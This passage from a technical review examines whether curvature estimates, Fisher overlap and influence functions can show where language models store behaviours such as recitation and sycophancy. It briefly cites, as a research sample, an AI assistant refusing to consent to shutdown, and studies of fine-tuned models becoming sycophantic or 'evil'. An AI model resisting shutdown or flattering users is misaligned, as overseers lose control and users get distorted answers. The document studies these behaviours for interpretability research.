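Merullo and colleagues' claim about the curvature spectrum does not depend on this comparison. They did not claim that directions with similar curvature form a mechanism, and Mayner did not test the order of the eigenvalues or repeat their edit. His results do count against treating a band of low-curvature directions as the mechanism for whatever behaviour it supports. Such a band could contain pieces of many unrelated, rarely used mechanisms. A more direct test would measure where the pieces of VPD's co-activation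 groups fall on the curvature spectrum. If Merullo and colleagues are right, the groups that the model needs on few inputs should lie mostly near the low-curvature end.

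## Whether the curvature estimates are accurate enough

Nobody has used exact curvature to localise a behaviour in a large language model, so all such work relies on approximations, and how accurate these must be depends on the claim. The edit that Merullo and colleagues made to remove recitation only requires ranking the directions within each weight matrix correctly by curvature. Comparing layers also requires eigenvalues on the same scale in every layer. Claiming that one particular direction stores a behaviour requires the most accuracy, because the estimated direction must itself be correct.

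### How much error each step adds

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, followed the steps from the Hessian to K-FAC in networks small enough to calculate the Hessian exactly. They trained the networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For a matrix Ĥ that approximates the Hessian H, they averaged this error over the training gradients v:

‖HĤ⁻¹v − v‖² / ‖v‖²

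If a direction is an eigenvector of both the true and estimated curvature matrices, with eigenvalues λ and λ̂ respectively, the error along it is (λ/λ̂ − 1)². The error is therefore 81 for a tenfold underestimate and 0.81 for a tenfold overestimate, regardless of the size of λ.

They also used each matrix in influence functions, which predict how a model's output would change if some training examples were left out. To check the predictions, they retrained 5,000 networks per setting, each on half the data. The table gives each step's share of the total error and of the total loss in prediction quality for a network with eight layers of 16 units.

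| Step | Error, 10 epochs | Error, 100 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | Loss in prediction quality, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton (Fisher) | 3.5% | 2.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| Separate blocks for each layer | 6.7% | 12.6% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| K-FAC's eigenvectors, corrected eigenvalues (EK-FAC) | 29.6% | 26.8% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| K-FAC's own eigenvalues | 60.2% | 58.1% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

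Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's eigenvalues cause most of the error. This was true at 10 and 100 epochs, but at 1,000 epochs the eigenvectors caused more. The largest source of error also isn't necessarily the most harmful. At 1,000 epochs, ignoring curvature between layers added only 8 per cent of the error but accounted for nearly half of the drop in prediction quality.

Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher seems to do almost no harm at 1,000 epochs, because the network had nearly fitted its training data. At 10 epochs, when the fit was still poor, the replacement added 3.5 per cent of the error but caused 72 per cent of the loss in prediction quality. Language models do not fit ordinary text as closely as the network fitted its data at 1,000 epochs.

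The Hessian and the Fisher also appear to still differ in a much larger model. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, used Wikipedia text to estimate the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. They found large negative eigenvalues, which a Fisher matrix cannot have.

The Fisher may suit localisation better, though, because when researchers say that a behaviour depends on certain weights, they mean roughly that changing those weights changes the model's predictions. Using the Fisher is riskier when a claim concerns the loss on particular answers, such as sycophantic replies written by someone else, because the model may predict those answers badly.

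### The order of directions within a matrix

Because K-FAC treats activations and gradients as independent, it can rank directions in the wrong order. The 2 by 2 example in the first section had A = diag(4, 1) and G = diag(9, 1), and K-FAC gave W₁₁, W₁₂, W₂₁ and W₂₂ curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1. Suppose that on half the tokens only input 1 is active and only output 2 has a gradient, and on the other half only input 2 is active and only output 1 has a gradient. A and G can be the same as before, but the true curvatures are 0, 18, 8 and 0, so W₁₁, which K-FAC ranks first, has no effect on the predictions.

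EK-FAC would fix the error in this example. *Under the Influence* (2026) presents it as a correction to K-FAC's products of eigenvalues. Merullo and colleagues used the uncorrected products to decide which components to delete, so their ranking could be wrong in the same way.

K-FAC's error may have made the result look weaker than it is. A model is confident when it recites, so the gradients are small when the activations typical of recitation are large. K-FAC would then overestimate the curvature of the directions used for recitation, and a corrected ranking would put them even lower. It could underestimate the curvature of the directions used for arithmetic if the model is often unsure of the next digit. Repeating the edit with EK-FAC would test both possibilities and need only one more pass through the data.

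The size of the error also varies between layers. *LSVD* (2026), a paper on compressing vision-language models, checks for this by dividing the trace of a layer's empirical Fisher by the trace of its K-FAC approximation. In the example above, this ratio, using the true curvatures, is 26/50 = 0.52, so K-FAC overestimates the total by almost a factor of two. An error that scaled every curvature in a matrix equally would not affect Merullo and colleagues' edit, because they kept a fixed fraction of the curvature in each matrix separately. It could distort a ranking that mixed directions from different layers.

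The "expand" version of K-FAC that Merullo and colleagues used makes a further simplification by dropping the curvature terms that link different positions in the text. Eschenhagen and colleagues show that this version is exact for deep linear networks, but in a transformer, activations at two positions can jointly affect a later prediction. The missing terms could matter for sycophancy, since a reply may depend on both an opinion early in the prompt and a question at the end.

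### Curvature between layers

Granziol and Juarev measured how much of the Hessian lies between layers. They divided a model's weights into one block per transformer layer and multiplied the full Hessian by a random vector. For each block, they compared the result with what that block's own curvature alone would give.

In a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 blocks, the two results had an average cosine similarity of 0.31 and a relative error of 0.94. For a random vector, the contributions from a block's own weights and from the other blocks should be roughly at right angles. A cosine of c then implies a relative error of √(1 − c²), or 0.95 here, which is close to the measured value. The same cosine implies that a block's own curvature supplies about 10 per cent of the squared length of the result. The other 27 blocks supply the rest, so each contributes on average about a third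 as much as the block itself. K-FAC discards even more, because it also separates the matrices within each layer.

Granziol and Juarev's second result is less convincing. In a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fine-tuned on code, the cosine was 0.004 and the relative error was 1.21. By the same reasoning, the relative error should not exceed 1. The difference between the two results had an average length of 0.0044, less than the numerical error of about 0.01 that they expect in 16-bit arithmetic. If they used that precision, the result could be mostly noise.

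Leaving out curvature between layers does not change the order of directions within one matrix, so it does not directly threaten Merullo and colleagues' ranking. But they edited six matrices at once, and curvature estimated separately for each matrix cannot predict the combined effect. The omission matters more for claims about which components in different layers work together, as Ji and colleagues' paired ablations in Pythia-1B suggest.

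In *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026) propose a way to estimate the missing terms in language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their method writes the empirical Fisher as a sum of Kronecker products, without separating the layers. They could check it against an exact Hessian only in a network with about 8,000 weights, where their best version explained 42 per cent of the Hessian's squared size.

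They then compressed pairs of layers in the language models and found that perplexity rose by more than the sum of the increases from compressing each layer alone. They interpret the excess as an interaction between the layers, but perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so some excess would appear even if the layers didn't interact. Suppose perplexity starts at 10 and compressing either of two layers adds 0.5 to the loss. Each compression alone raises perplexity by about 6.5. If the two effects on the loss add up, compressing both layers raises perplexity by about 17.2, which is 4.2 more than the sum. Calculating the excess from the loss instead would remove this problem.

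### Labels and sample size

Many studies use the empirical Fisher to save computation. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that this is still common in elastic weight consolidation. It attributes the usual justification to Chaudhry and colleagues, who argue that a well-trained model's predictions approach the true distribution of labels, so the empirical Fisher should behave like the Fisher. This argument is less plausible for localising a behaviour, because the labels are often answers the model did not write, such as the GPT-4o refusals that Guo and colleagues used.

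The choice of labels can also change which part of an answer a researcher localises. Suppose a model gives the first token of a 50-token refusal a probability of 0.5 and each of the other 49 a probability of 0.99. In the one-weight example from the first section, a token with probability p contributes (1 − p)² to the empirical Fisher and p(1 − p) to the Fisher. If the tokens are otherwise alike, the first one supplies 98 per cent of the empirical Fisher but only 34 per cent of the Fisher. A researcher using the empirical Fisher would therefore mostly find weights involved in starting a refusal, while one using the Fisher would mostly find weights involved in wording the rest. The empirical result might be more useful for some purposes, but it would change as soon as the model became more confident about the first token.

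A larger sample doesn't necessarily solve this. *Affect and Effect* (2026) found that the two matrices became similar after about 500 samples in models that classify emotions from brain recordings. That can happen when the model's predicted probabilities match how often the labels occur. If they don't, more data only makes the estimate of the wrong matrix more precise.

Merullo and colleagues sampled their labels. They used about 20 million tokens, which was probably enough to estimate the broad shape of the spectrum. The Marchenko-Pastur law gives a rough idea of the sampling error. If the true eigenvalues of a d by d covariance matrix are all 1, estimates from N independent samples range from about (1 − √(d/N))² to (1 + √(d/N))². With d = 4,096 and 20 million independent tokens, the range is 0.97 to 1.03. Tokens from the same text are not independent, but counting each 512-token sequence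 as a single sample still gives about 39,000 samples and a range of 0.46 to 1.75. That error is small compared with a spectrum that covers several orders of magnitude. Studies that estimate a behaviour's curvature from 100 examples have far less data.

The sample of twenty million tokens is also a tiny fraction of the trillions that OLMo-2 7B was trained on. A memorised passage outside the sample adds nothing to the estimate, so directions that matter only for that passage are estimated to have low curvature by default.

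### The bottom of the spectrum

Direct measurements of the Hessian cannot yet show what is at the bottom. Granziol and Juarev never form the matrix. They estimate its product with a vector v from two gradients:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

Higher-order terms distort the estimates if the step size ε is too large, and rounding errors distort them if it is too small. In Pythia-160M, the largest eigenvalues stood out only when ε was between 0.0001 and 0.001. In 32-bit arithmetic, the estimates are typically off by about 10⁻⁵, so eigenvalues smaller than that can't be distinguished from zero.

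They used these products in the Lanczos algorithm, which finds the most extreme eigenvalues first. For the 120-billion-parameter model they ran ten iterations, which give at most ten approximate eigenvalues per starting vector. They found that 30 times more data barely changed the spectrum of Pythia-160M, which is therefore reassuring about the spectrum's overall shape, but not about individual directions near zero.

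K-FAC can produce a complete list of eigenvalues because A and G are small enough to decompose in full, but the smallest ones may be inaccurate. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding errors can be larger than eigenvalues below about one ten-millionth of the largest. Hong and colleagues' accuracy tests are little help in judging these small eigenvalues, because they compared eigenvectors only in the top 20 per cent of the spectrum and discarded eigenvalues below 10⁻⁴.

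Eigenvectors are even harder to estimate when their eigenvalues are close together. Suppose an estimation error of 0.001 couples two eigenvectors. If their eigenvalues are 36 and 9, the estimated eigenvectors turn by about 0.002 degrees. If the eigenvalues are 0.0011 and 0.0010, they turn by about 44 degrees, so each estimated eigenvector is an almost equal mixture of the two true ones.

Mixing among the low-curvature directions does little harm to Merullo and colleagues' edit, because the edit deletes those directions together and so removes the same material however it is divided among them. Errors matter mainly near the cut-off, where they can move a component from the deleted group to the retained one. Estimates of this kind can therefore contain considerable error and still support the claim that recitation depends on a broad low-curvature band, but they could not show that one eigenvector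 in that band stores a particular quotation or habit.

### Whether eigenvectors last through training

Even an accurately estimated eigenvector may change as training continues. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca, 2026) tracked the three leading Hessian eigenvectors of small image classifiers over 100,000 training steps. With stochastic gradient descent, the leading eigenvector gradually became more stable. With Adam, it kept changing until it differed from its earlier direction almost as much as the leading eigenvectors of two randomly initialised networks differ from each other.

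Developers usually train language models with variants of Adam, so a direction found at one checkpoint may no longer be an eigenvector after further training. The space spanned by several leading eigenvectors can be more stable than any one of them, because they can rotate or exchange places within it. This is another reason to prefer claims about bands. But the study used networks with only about 90,000 weights and did not cover low-curvature directions or the K-FAC basis. Later movement doesn't invalidate an analysis of a finished model, but researchers should estimate the curvature again after fine-tuning.

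### Rescaling the weights

The remaining problem would exist even if every estimate were exact. The up and down projections can exchange scale, as the previous section described, because the up projection enters the output of a gated feed-forward block linearly:

W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where σ is the activation function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Multiplying one row of W_up by c and dividing the matching column of W_down by c divides the Fisher values of that row by c² and multiplies those of the column by c².

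Suppose the 2 by 2 matrix from the earlier example is an up projection, and c = 4 for its first row:

| Weight | Eigenvalue before rescaling | Eigenvalue after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| W₁₁ | 36 | 2.25 |
| W₁₂ | 9 | 0.56 |
| W₂₁ | 4 | 4 |
| W₂₂ | 1 | 1 |

An edit that retains 60 per cent of the curvature keeps only W₁₁ before rescaling, but keeps W₂₁ and W₁₁ afterwards. The original and rescaled models therefore behave differently after the edit, although they behaved identically before it. If G is not diagonal, rescaling also changes the eigenvectors.

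This is a version of an old objection to sharpness measures, which *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) traces to Dinh and colleagues (2017). Using the Fisher matrix does not avoid it. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) explains that the matrix transforms along with the weights, so the predicted effect of a given change to the model, ½ δᵀFδ, stays the same. But the eigenvalues can change, because each one measures the effect of a step of length 1, and rescaling the weights changes which steps have length 1.

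One reply is that a trained model has one particular set of weights, so the rescaled alternatives are hypothetical. Training also does not choose the scale at random, because weight decay pushes each row of W_up towards the same length as the matching column of W_down. Merullo and colleagues found a sharper separation in vision transformers with stronger weight decay, but this does not support the reply. Standard vision transformers have no gate, and their activation function (GELU) does not scale in proportion to its input, so they cannot be rescaled in this way without changing their output. Weight decay must have sharpened the separation in some other way.

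Curvature measured at the model's actual weights is useful for claims about fragility. Fine-tuning moves those weights, so it matters in which directions the loss rises steeply. Curvature is less useful for claims about where a behaviour is stored. Two models can perform the same computation even if one has larger numbers in one matrix and smaller numbers in the next. Their curvature can differ, but they should store the behaviour in the same place.

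Researchers could test how much the scale of the weights affects the ranking by rescaling every neuron so that its row and column have equal lengths, then repeating the analysis. The model's outputs would not change, so any change in the ranking would be due to scale. Merullo and colleagues do not report such a test. Researchers could also multiply curvature by the size of the weights, as *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) does. Rescaling does not affect the saliency score in *Optimal Brain Damage*, ½hw², either, because the squared weight w² rises by the same factor by which the curvature h falls.

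Comparing two datasets on the same weights also removes much of the problem. Rescaling a row by c divides its Fisher values on both refusals and ordinary text by c², so their ratio does not change. A weight's ratio is therefore safer evidence than its curvature rank, if both values are large enough to estimate reliably.

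## What similarity between two behaviours' curvature measures

Curvature can also help researchers compare behaviours. If sycophantic replies used the weights in much the same way as recited text, sycophancy might be a set of narrow habits learned from particular examples instead of a by-product of more general skills. The three main measures are the activation ratio, which compares what enters a weight matrix; Fisher overlap, which compares how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight; and influence functions, which compare the gradients of particular answers. These measures can give opposite results for the same pair of behaviours.

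### The activation ratio

Let C = uvᵀ be a component of the curvature basis. Its activation ratio for two kinds of input is

R = (average of ‖Cx‖ over the first kind) / (average of ‖Cx‖ over the second kind)

where x is the vector of activations entering the weight matrix. Because u has length 1, ‖Cx‖ is just |v·x|, and the output side of the component drops out. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, each v belongs to 4,096 components. Their curvatures may differ greatly, but they all have the same ratio.

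An activation ratio near 1 shows that two kinds of input activate a direction equally strongly, but not that the same weights produce the answers. Suppose two tasks both send the activations (2, 1) into a 2 by 2 matrix W, but the first task's answers depend only on output 1 and the second's only on output 2. Every activation ratio is 1, yet the tasks' answers depend on different weights, because the first task has non-zero gradients only for W₁₁ and W₁₂, and the second only for W₂₁ and W₂₂.

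Researchers usually calculate the ratio for a whole band of directions, which weakens the conclusion further. The bottom half of the spectrum for a 4,096-dimensional input contains 2,048 directions, and two kinds of input could activate this band equally strongly while using different directions within it. Similar ratios for sycophancy and recitation would place them in the same part of the spectrum, but a researcher would have to compare individual directions to see whether the two behaviours use the same ones.

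Comparisons of training data attribution methods, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer, give another reason not to substitute activations for gradients. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 such methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately well on how to score the documents, but agreement was low between methods that used different kinds, such as gradients, internal activations and shared words. Where methods of different kinds did agree, the reasons seemed to include quirks of the prompts and overlapping vocabulary.

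### Confounds and controls

Activation ratios are sensitive to several differences between datasets that have nothing to do with the behaviour:

| Confound | Effect on the ratio | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Activation size | Larger activations raise the ratio in every band | Scale every activation vector to the same length, or divide the bottom band's ratio by the top band's |
| Prompt format | Role labels, answer letters and other template text activate directions of their own | Use one template for both datasets and measure at matching positions |
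| Rare tokens | Unusual tokens may activate directions that ordinary text seldom uses | Match token frequencies, or compare the same tokens in different contexts |
| Length | Activations differ between early and late positions | Compare the same positions in texts of the same length, leaving out the first token |
| Chat data scored against pre-training statistics | Chat text may look unusual whatever the behaviour | Re-estimate A and G on neutral chats, and compare sycophantic chats with honest ones |

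Activation size is the easiest of these to rule out. If one dataset's activations were 1.5 times as large in every direction, every ratio would be 1.5. In Merullo and colleagues' comparison, the top and bottom of the spectrum moved opposite ways. A difference in size alone could not cause that.

Rare tokens are harder to rule out as an explanation, because many of the memorised passages were HTML or lists of numbers, which contain different tokens from ordinary prose. A better comparison would use HTML and lists of numbers that the model has seen but cannot recite.

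Prompt length can have a large effect on the average activation because the first token of a prompt often has much larger activations than the rest. Suppose its activation is 100 and every other token's is 1. The average is then 10.9 for a 10-token prompt and 1.99 for a 100-token prompt, a ratio of about 5.5, even if the model processes the remaining tokens in the same way.

The last confound matters most for sycophancy. Merullo and colleagues estimated curvature from samples of OLMo's training mixtures, but sycophancy usually appears in conversations with a chat model. Suppose sycophantic chats activate the bottom band 1.35 times as strongly as web text does, and neutral chats activate it 1.30 times as strongly. Sycophancy would then account for a difference of only about 4 per cent, although the comparison with web text alone would suggest a resemblance to recitation.

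### Fisher overlap

Fisher overlap includes the gradient side. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used it in their work on elastic weight consolidation to see whether a network reused the same weights for different tasks. The calculation starts with the Fisher matrices of one model on two datasets. Dividing each by its trace gives F̂₁ and F̂₂, which discards any difference in overall size. The squared Fréchet distance between them is

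d² = ½ tr(F̂₁ + F̂₂ − 2(F̂₁F̂₂)^½)

and the overlap is 1 − d². Both traces are 1, so this simplifies to tr((F̂₁F̂₂)^½). According to *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026), an overlap of 1 means that one Fisher matrix is a scaled version of the other, and an overlap of 0 means that the tasks use entirely distinct sets of parameters.

Most researchers can only afford the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. If its normalised entries are aᵢ for one dataset and bᵢ for the other, the overlap becomes

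Σ √(aᵢbᵢ)

The overlap can easily be high even when two tasks depend on the weights in very different proportions. Suppose a model has two weights. One task has 90 per cent of its Fisher trace on the first weight and 10 per cent on the second, while the other task has 50 per cent on each. Their overlap is √0.45 + √0.05 ≈ 0.89.

Even unrelated tasks can have a high overlap. If each task's Fisher values independently followed an exponential distribution, the expected overlap in a large model would be about 0.79. A more uneven distribution would lower it, for example to 0.37 for a log-normal distribution with a geometric standard deviation of about 7.4. Because the tasks are equally unrelated in both cases, an overlap can't be interpreted without a baseline from the same model.

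A good baseline would use unrelated data in the same format, such as chats about recipes. The overlap between two halves of the sycophancy dataset gives a practical ceiling, because sampling error will keep that overlap below 1. Suppose the overlap between sycophancy and flattery is 0.90, the unrelated baseline is 0.88 and the ceiling is 0.95. The overlap between sycophancy and flattery is then only 29 per cent (0.02/0.07) of the way from the baseline to the ceiling.

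Using only the diagonal can also hide a complete difference between tasks. Suppose one task depends on w₁ + w₂ and another on w₁ − w₂. Each has half its diagonal Fisher on each weight, so the diagonal overlap is 1. The full matrices have an overlap of 0, because changing the weights along the direction that matters for one task doesn't affect the other. An overlap of 0 between full matrices therefore means that the tasks depend on separate directions, but they may still share the same weights.

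With K-FAC, the overlap for one weight matrix is the product of two simpler overlaps, one between the activation covariances and one between the gradient covariances:

overlap(G₁ ⊗ A₁, G₂ ⊗ A₂) = overlap(G₁, G₂) × overlap(A₁, A₂)

In the earlier example of two tasks with the same activations but different relevant outputs, the activation overlap is 1 and the gradient overlap is 0, so the product is 0. Reporting the two factors separately would show whether a similarity comes from the matrix's inputs or from how its output affects the answer.

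Rescaling the weights can change Fisher overlap, but it doesn't change the ratio of two tasks' Fisher values for one weight. Suppose we multiply the first weight in the two-weight example by 10 and divide a later weight by 10, so that the model still computes the same function. Both tasks' Fisher values for the first weight fall by a factor of 100, and the overlap across the example's two weights rises from 0.89 to 0.98.

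*Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* reports a result that fits the idea of shared and specialised components. The paper groups the weights of RoBERTa, an older language model, by singular value. For each group, it measures the Fisher overlap between BookCorpus, part of the model's pre-training data, and each task in GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The overlap fell steadily from the groups with the largest singular values to those with the smallest. The smaller components may be less useful for the new tasks, as the paper concludes, but the overlap would also fall if their Fisher values were just more uneven, as in the log-normal example. An unrelated baseline for each group would help separate these explanations.

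### Why the Fisher ignores the correct answer

The most serious limitation for studying sycophancy follows from the definition of the Fisher matrix. For N prompts xᵢ with one-token answers, it is

F = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_y p(y|xᵢ) ∇log p(y|xᵢ) ∇log p(y|xᵢ)ᵀ

This is the earlier definition with the average over the model's own predictions written as a sum. It does not use the answer recorded in the dataset.

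Suppose two datasets contain the same prompts, each of which states a false opinion and asks the model whether it is true. One dataset marks the sycophantic "yes" as correct and the other marks the honest "no". Their Fisher matrices are identical, so their overlap is exactly 1, and it would still be 1 if the answers were assigned at random. The activation ratios would also be 1, because the model reads the same prompts. A Fisher matrix from sycophancy prompts therefore measures how sensitive the model's choice between "yes" and "no" is, including its tendency to answer honestly.

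The empirical Fisher does use the recorded answers, but this helps less than one might expect. Let p be the probability of "yes", and suppose every token other than "yes" and "no" has negligible probability. If z is the difference between their scores, the gradients are

∇log p(yes) = (1 − p)∇z and ∇log p(no) = −p∇z

The empirical Fisher for a single prompt is therefore (1 − p)²∇z∇zᵀ if the dataset's label is "yes" and p²∇z∇zᵀ if it is "no". At p = 0.8, the multipliers are 0.04 and 0.64, a 16-fold difference. But both matrices are multiples of ∇z∇zᵀ, so dividing each by its trace makes them identical, and their overlap is still 1.

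With several prompts, the overlap can fall, but for a misleading reason. Suppose two prompts have gradients ∇z of equal length at right angles. The model says "yes" with probability 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second:

| Recorded answer | Weight on the first prompt | Weight on the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic, "yes" | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Honest, "no" | 0.81 | 0.01 |

After normalisation, the overlap is 0.22, even though the same two gradients produced both matrices. The overlap is low because the empirical Fisher counts prompts more heavily when the model assigns the recorded answer a low probability, not because sycophancy and honesty use different weights. If the model had said "yes" with probability 0.9 on both prompts, the overlap would have been 1.

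*Fisher Task Distance and Its Application in Neural Architecture Search* (2021) uses the empirical Fisher to define a distance between tasks. It compares networks trained on two tasks, using test data from one of those tasks. A small distance would therefore be evidence of how similarly two networks respond to one task, not of whether one network stores two behaviours in the same place.

### Longer answers

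When an answer is longer than one token, the Fisher matrix depends on the recorded text of the answer. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) explains that the correct procedure for a language model is to keep the real text as the input and sample only the labels. For the third token of an answer, for example, the model reads the prompt and the first two recorded tokens, and the label is sampled from the model's prediction.

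The first token still contributes the same amount whichever answer the dataset records. Later tokens can contribute different amounts because they follow different text, either "Yes, Sydney is" or "No, it is". The Fisher matrices for the two answers will therefore differ, but only because of how the model continues an opening it was given. As in the earlier example of a 50-token refusal, the later tokens can also outweigh the choice made at the first token.

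A researcher could instead let the model generate whole answers from the prompt. The Fisher information would then again not depend on the recorded answers, however long they were. Grosse and colleagues distinguish the Fisher information of a model that generates whole texts from the version they use, which takes the preceding text as given.

Comparing the Fisher between behaviours would be more meaningful if the prompts differed, for example if the same question appeared with and without a user's opinion. Any difference in curvature would then come from the opinion, but it might reflect the model reading the opinion as well as deferring to it. A useful control would be the same question with an opinion that the model usually ignores.

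The influence function keeps the sign of the gradient, but no version of the Fisher can show whether a change in the weights would make an answer more or less likely, because the gradients g and −g have the same outer product.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how training on one example would change a model's response to another. The score is

gᵀH⁻¹g′

where g is the gradient of the loss on the answer of interest, g′ is the gradient on a training example, and H is the Hessian of the training loss. To see where this comes from, suppose training gives the new example a small extra weight ε. At the old minimum, the average gradient was zero. At the new one, the weights have moved by δ, and the gradients must balance again, so

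Hδ + εg′ = 0, which gives δ = −εH⁻¹g′

This changes the loss on the answer of interest by gᵀδ = −ε gᵀH⁻¹g′. A positive score therefore means training on the example makes the answer more likely.

Curvature has a different role here than in Fisher overlap. The same H, estimated on general training data, applies to every pair of examples. As in the update that Bach and colleagues used to restore refusals, the weights move furthest where curvature is low. If two directions have curvatures of 4 and 0.1, and the gradients are g = (1, 0.4) and g′ = (1, −0.4), the ordinary product of the gradients is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, which suggests that the two examples reinforce each other. The influence score divides each term by its curvature, giving 0.25 − 1.6 = −1.35, so by this measure the examples conflict.

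The low-curvature directions that affect the score most are also the hardest to estimate. Researchers therefore use a Gauss-Newton matrix and add a constant, called damping, to every eigenvalue. Grosse and colleagues set this constant to a tenth of each layer's average eigenvalue. In the example above, the damping would be 0.205, and the score would shrink from −1.35 to −0.29.

To compare two behaviours, a researcher can average the gradients over examples of each and divide the score by √(gᵀH⁻¹g × g′ᵀH⁻¹g′). The result lies between −1 and 1. For the prompt with a "yes" or "no" answer, it is −1, because training the model to give one answer makes the other less likely. The other measures do not detect this opposition:

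| Measure | What it compares | Result for "yes" and "no" on one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Activation ratio | Size of the inputs along a direction | 1 |
| Fisher overlap | Sensitivity of the model's predictions | 1 |
| Empirical Fisher overlap | Squared gradients of the recorded answers | 1 |
| Normalised influence | Direction of the recorded answers' gradients | −1 |

A result of −1 means that the gradients for sycophancy and honesty point in exactly opposite directions, so the same weights control both answers.

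An exact influence score is also unaffected by rescaling the weights, because the resulting changes in g, H and g′ cancel in the product. Damping interferes with this cancellation because it adds the same amount in every direction, whatever the scale of the weights.

### Which layers carry influence

K-FAC and EK-FAC ignore curvature between weight matrices, so an influence score splits into a sum with one term per layer:

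gᵀH⁻¹g′ ≈ Σ_ℓ g_ℓᵀH_ℓ⁻¹g′_ℓ

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to calculate these terms for the feed-forward blocks of four language models, ranging from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. On average, influence was spread about evenly across the layers, but Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* reports that for individual answers it was often concentrated in particular parts of the network. Layers near the input and output responded more to wording, while the middle layers responded more to abstract themes.

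The most influential examples also changed with model size. In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. In the smallest model, the most influential texts shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the query but had little else to do with the subject. In the largest model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave its computer, Hal, behind. Two behaviours may therefore look similar in a small model because they share wording that matters less in a larger one.

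Curvature seems to improve these estimates. In the 810-million-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues found that plain gradient products selected texts with no noticeable connection to the query, whereas EK-FAC selected texts that at least shared tokens with it. They checked their scores against small simulated changes around the trained weights instead of retraining the model, so the scores might miss larger changes in how the network is organised.

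The even spread across layers is weaker evidence about where behaviours are stored than it might appear. Dividing by each layer's curvature removes differences in gradient size between layers, which may make their shares more equal. Ignoring curvature between layers can also remove real influence. For example, a model could have two layers with one weight each, and an H with 1s on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. If g = (1, 0) and g′ = (0, 1), the exact score is −0.67, but the sum over layers is 0.

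A layer's share also describes what would change if the model trained on an example, which may not include everything the answer depends on. An answer could rely on an early layer that recognises the question, even if new training would mostly change a later one. The predicted changes can be specific enough to depend on word order. A training text had substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer, so two texts could express the same fact and have almost no influence on each other.

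Later researchers have disagreed about which layers to use when using all of them is impractical. Yeh and colleagues argued in 2022 that the first layers were the most informative, because influence scores cancelled out less there. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) finds that this cancellation is an unreliable guide and that middle attention layers give better estimates. It also gets better results by combining layers through rankings or votes instead of averaging their scores. Both papers looked for the layers that best identify influential training data, which need not be the layers where the model stores the behaviour.

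### Influence functions applied to sycophancy

Grosse and colleagues studied pre-trained models, so their scores help to explain how a model became able to give a response rather than why a finished assistant gives it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, applied influence functions to fine-tuning and tested the results by retraining. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on four datasets in which half the answers were sound and half contained biased opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice or arithmetic mistakes. They then ranked the examples by their estimated influence on sycophantic or "evil" responses and retrained the models without the highest-ranked ones.

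Removing these examples substantially reduced the unwanted traits, as rated by another language model. But ordinary influence functions were not the best way to find the examples. A sycophantic reply also has a subject and a style, and its gradient reflects all three. One test of the "evil" trait used a reply about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The features that ordinary influence functions ranked highest for it included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

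Kowal and colleagues therefore replaced g with the gradient of v·a, where a is the model's activation vector at one layer and v is a direction associated with the trait. With Qwen, this method, Concept Influence, reduced sycophancy more than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets. Both methods used the same type of curvature estimate, so the improvement came from a better definition of the behaviour. Their scores correlated at only about 0.37 to 0.45 on most of the datasets, so a comparison can depend heavily on that definition.

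Another method uses only activations, scoring each training example by v·a. It worked well when the fine-tuning data resembled the situations used to test the trait. On the arithmetic dataset, it sometimes failed entirely to identify harmful examples, and the gradient-based methods were more reliable. However, the activation-only method gave the best overall results on a set of real conversations.

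For sycophancy in Qwen, the best method on the opinion and medical datasets compared activations on the training answer with activations on the answer the model would have given by itself. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this comparison helped because Qwen was already slightly sycophantic. An example may look very sycophantic but change the model little in training if it matches what the model already does. An activation ratio calculated only on sycophantic replies would not distinguish such examples from those that would change the model more.

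Many layers evidently contain similar information about which examples matter, so the experiments do not identify a small group of layers where the behaviours are stored. Kowal and colleagues calculated influence using attention layers, whereas Grosse and colleagues had used feed-forward blocks. When Kowal and colleagues kept only every fifth or sixth layer, the scores still had a correlation above 0.9 with the full results in almost all cases, although the correlation fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 on the medical and arithmetic datasets. Using fewer layers requires less computation, but the similarity between layers means that a high score in one layer is poor evidence that the behaviour is stored there in particular.

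## Whether intervening on a direction shows that a behaviour is stored there

Interventions give more direct evidence than activation ratios, Fisher overlap and influence scores, which are all measured without changing the model. A researcher deletes some weight directions, finds that a behaviour has disappeared, and concludes that the model stored the behaviour in those directions.

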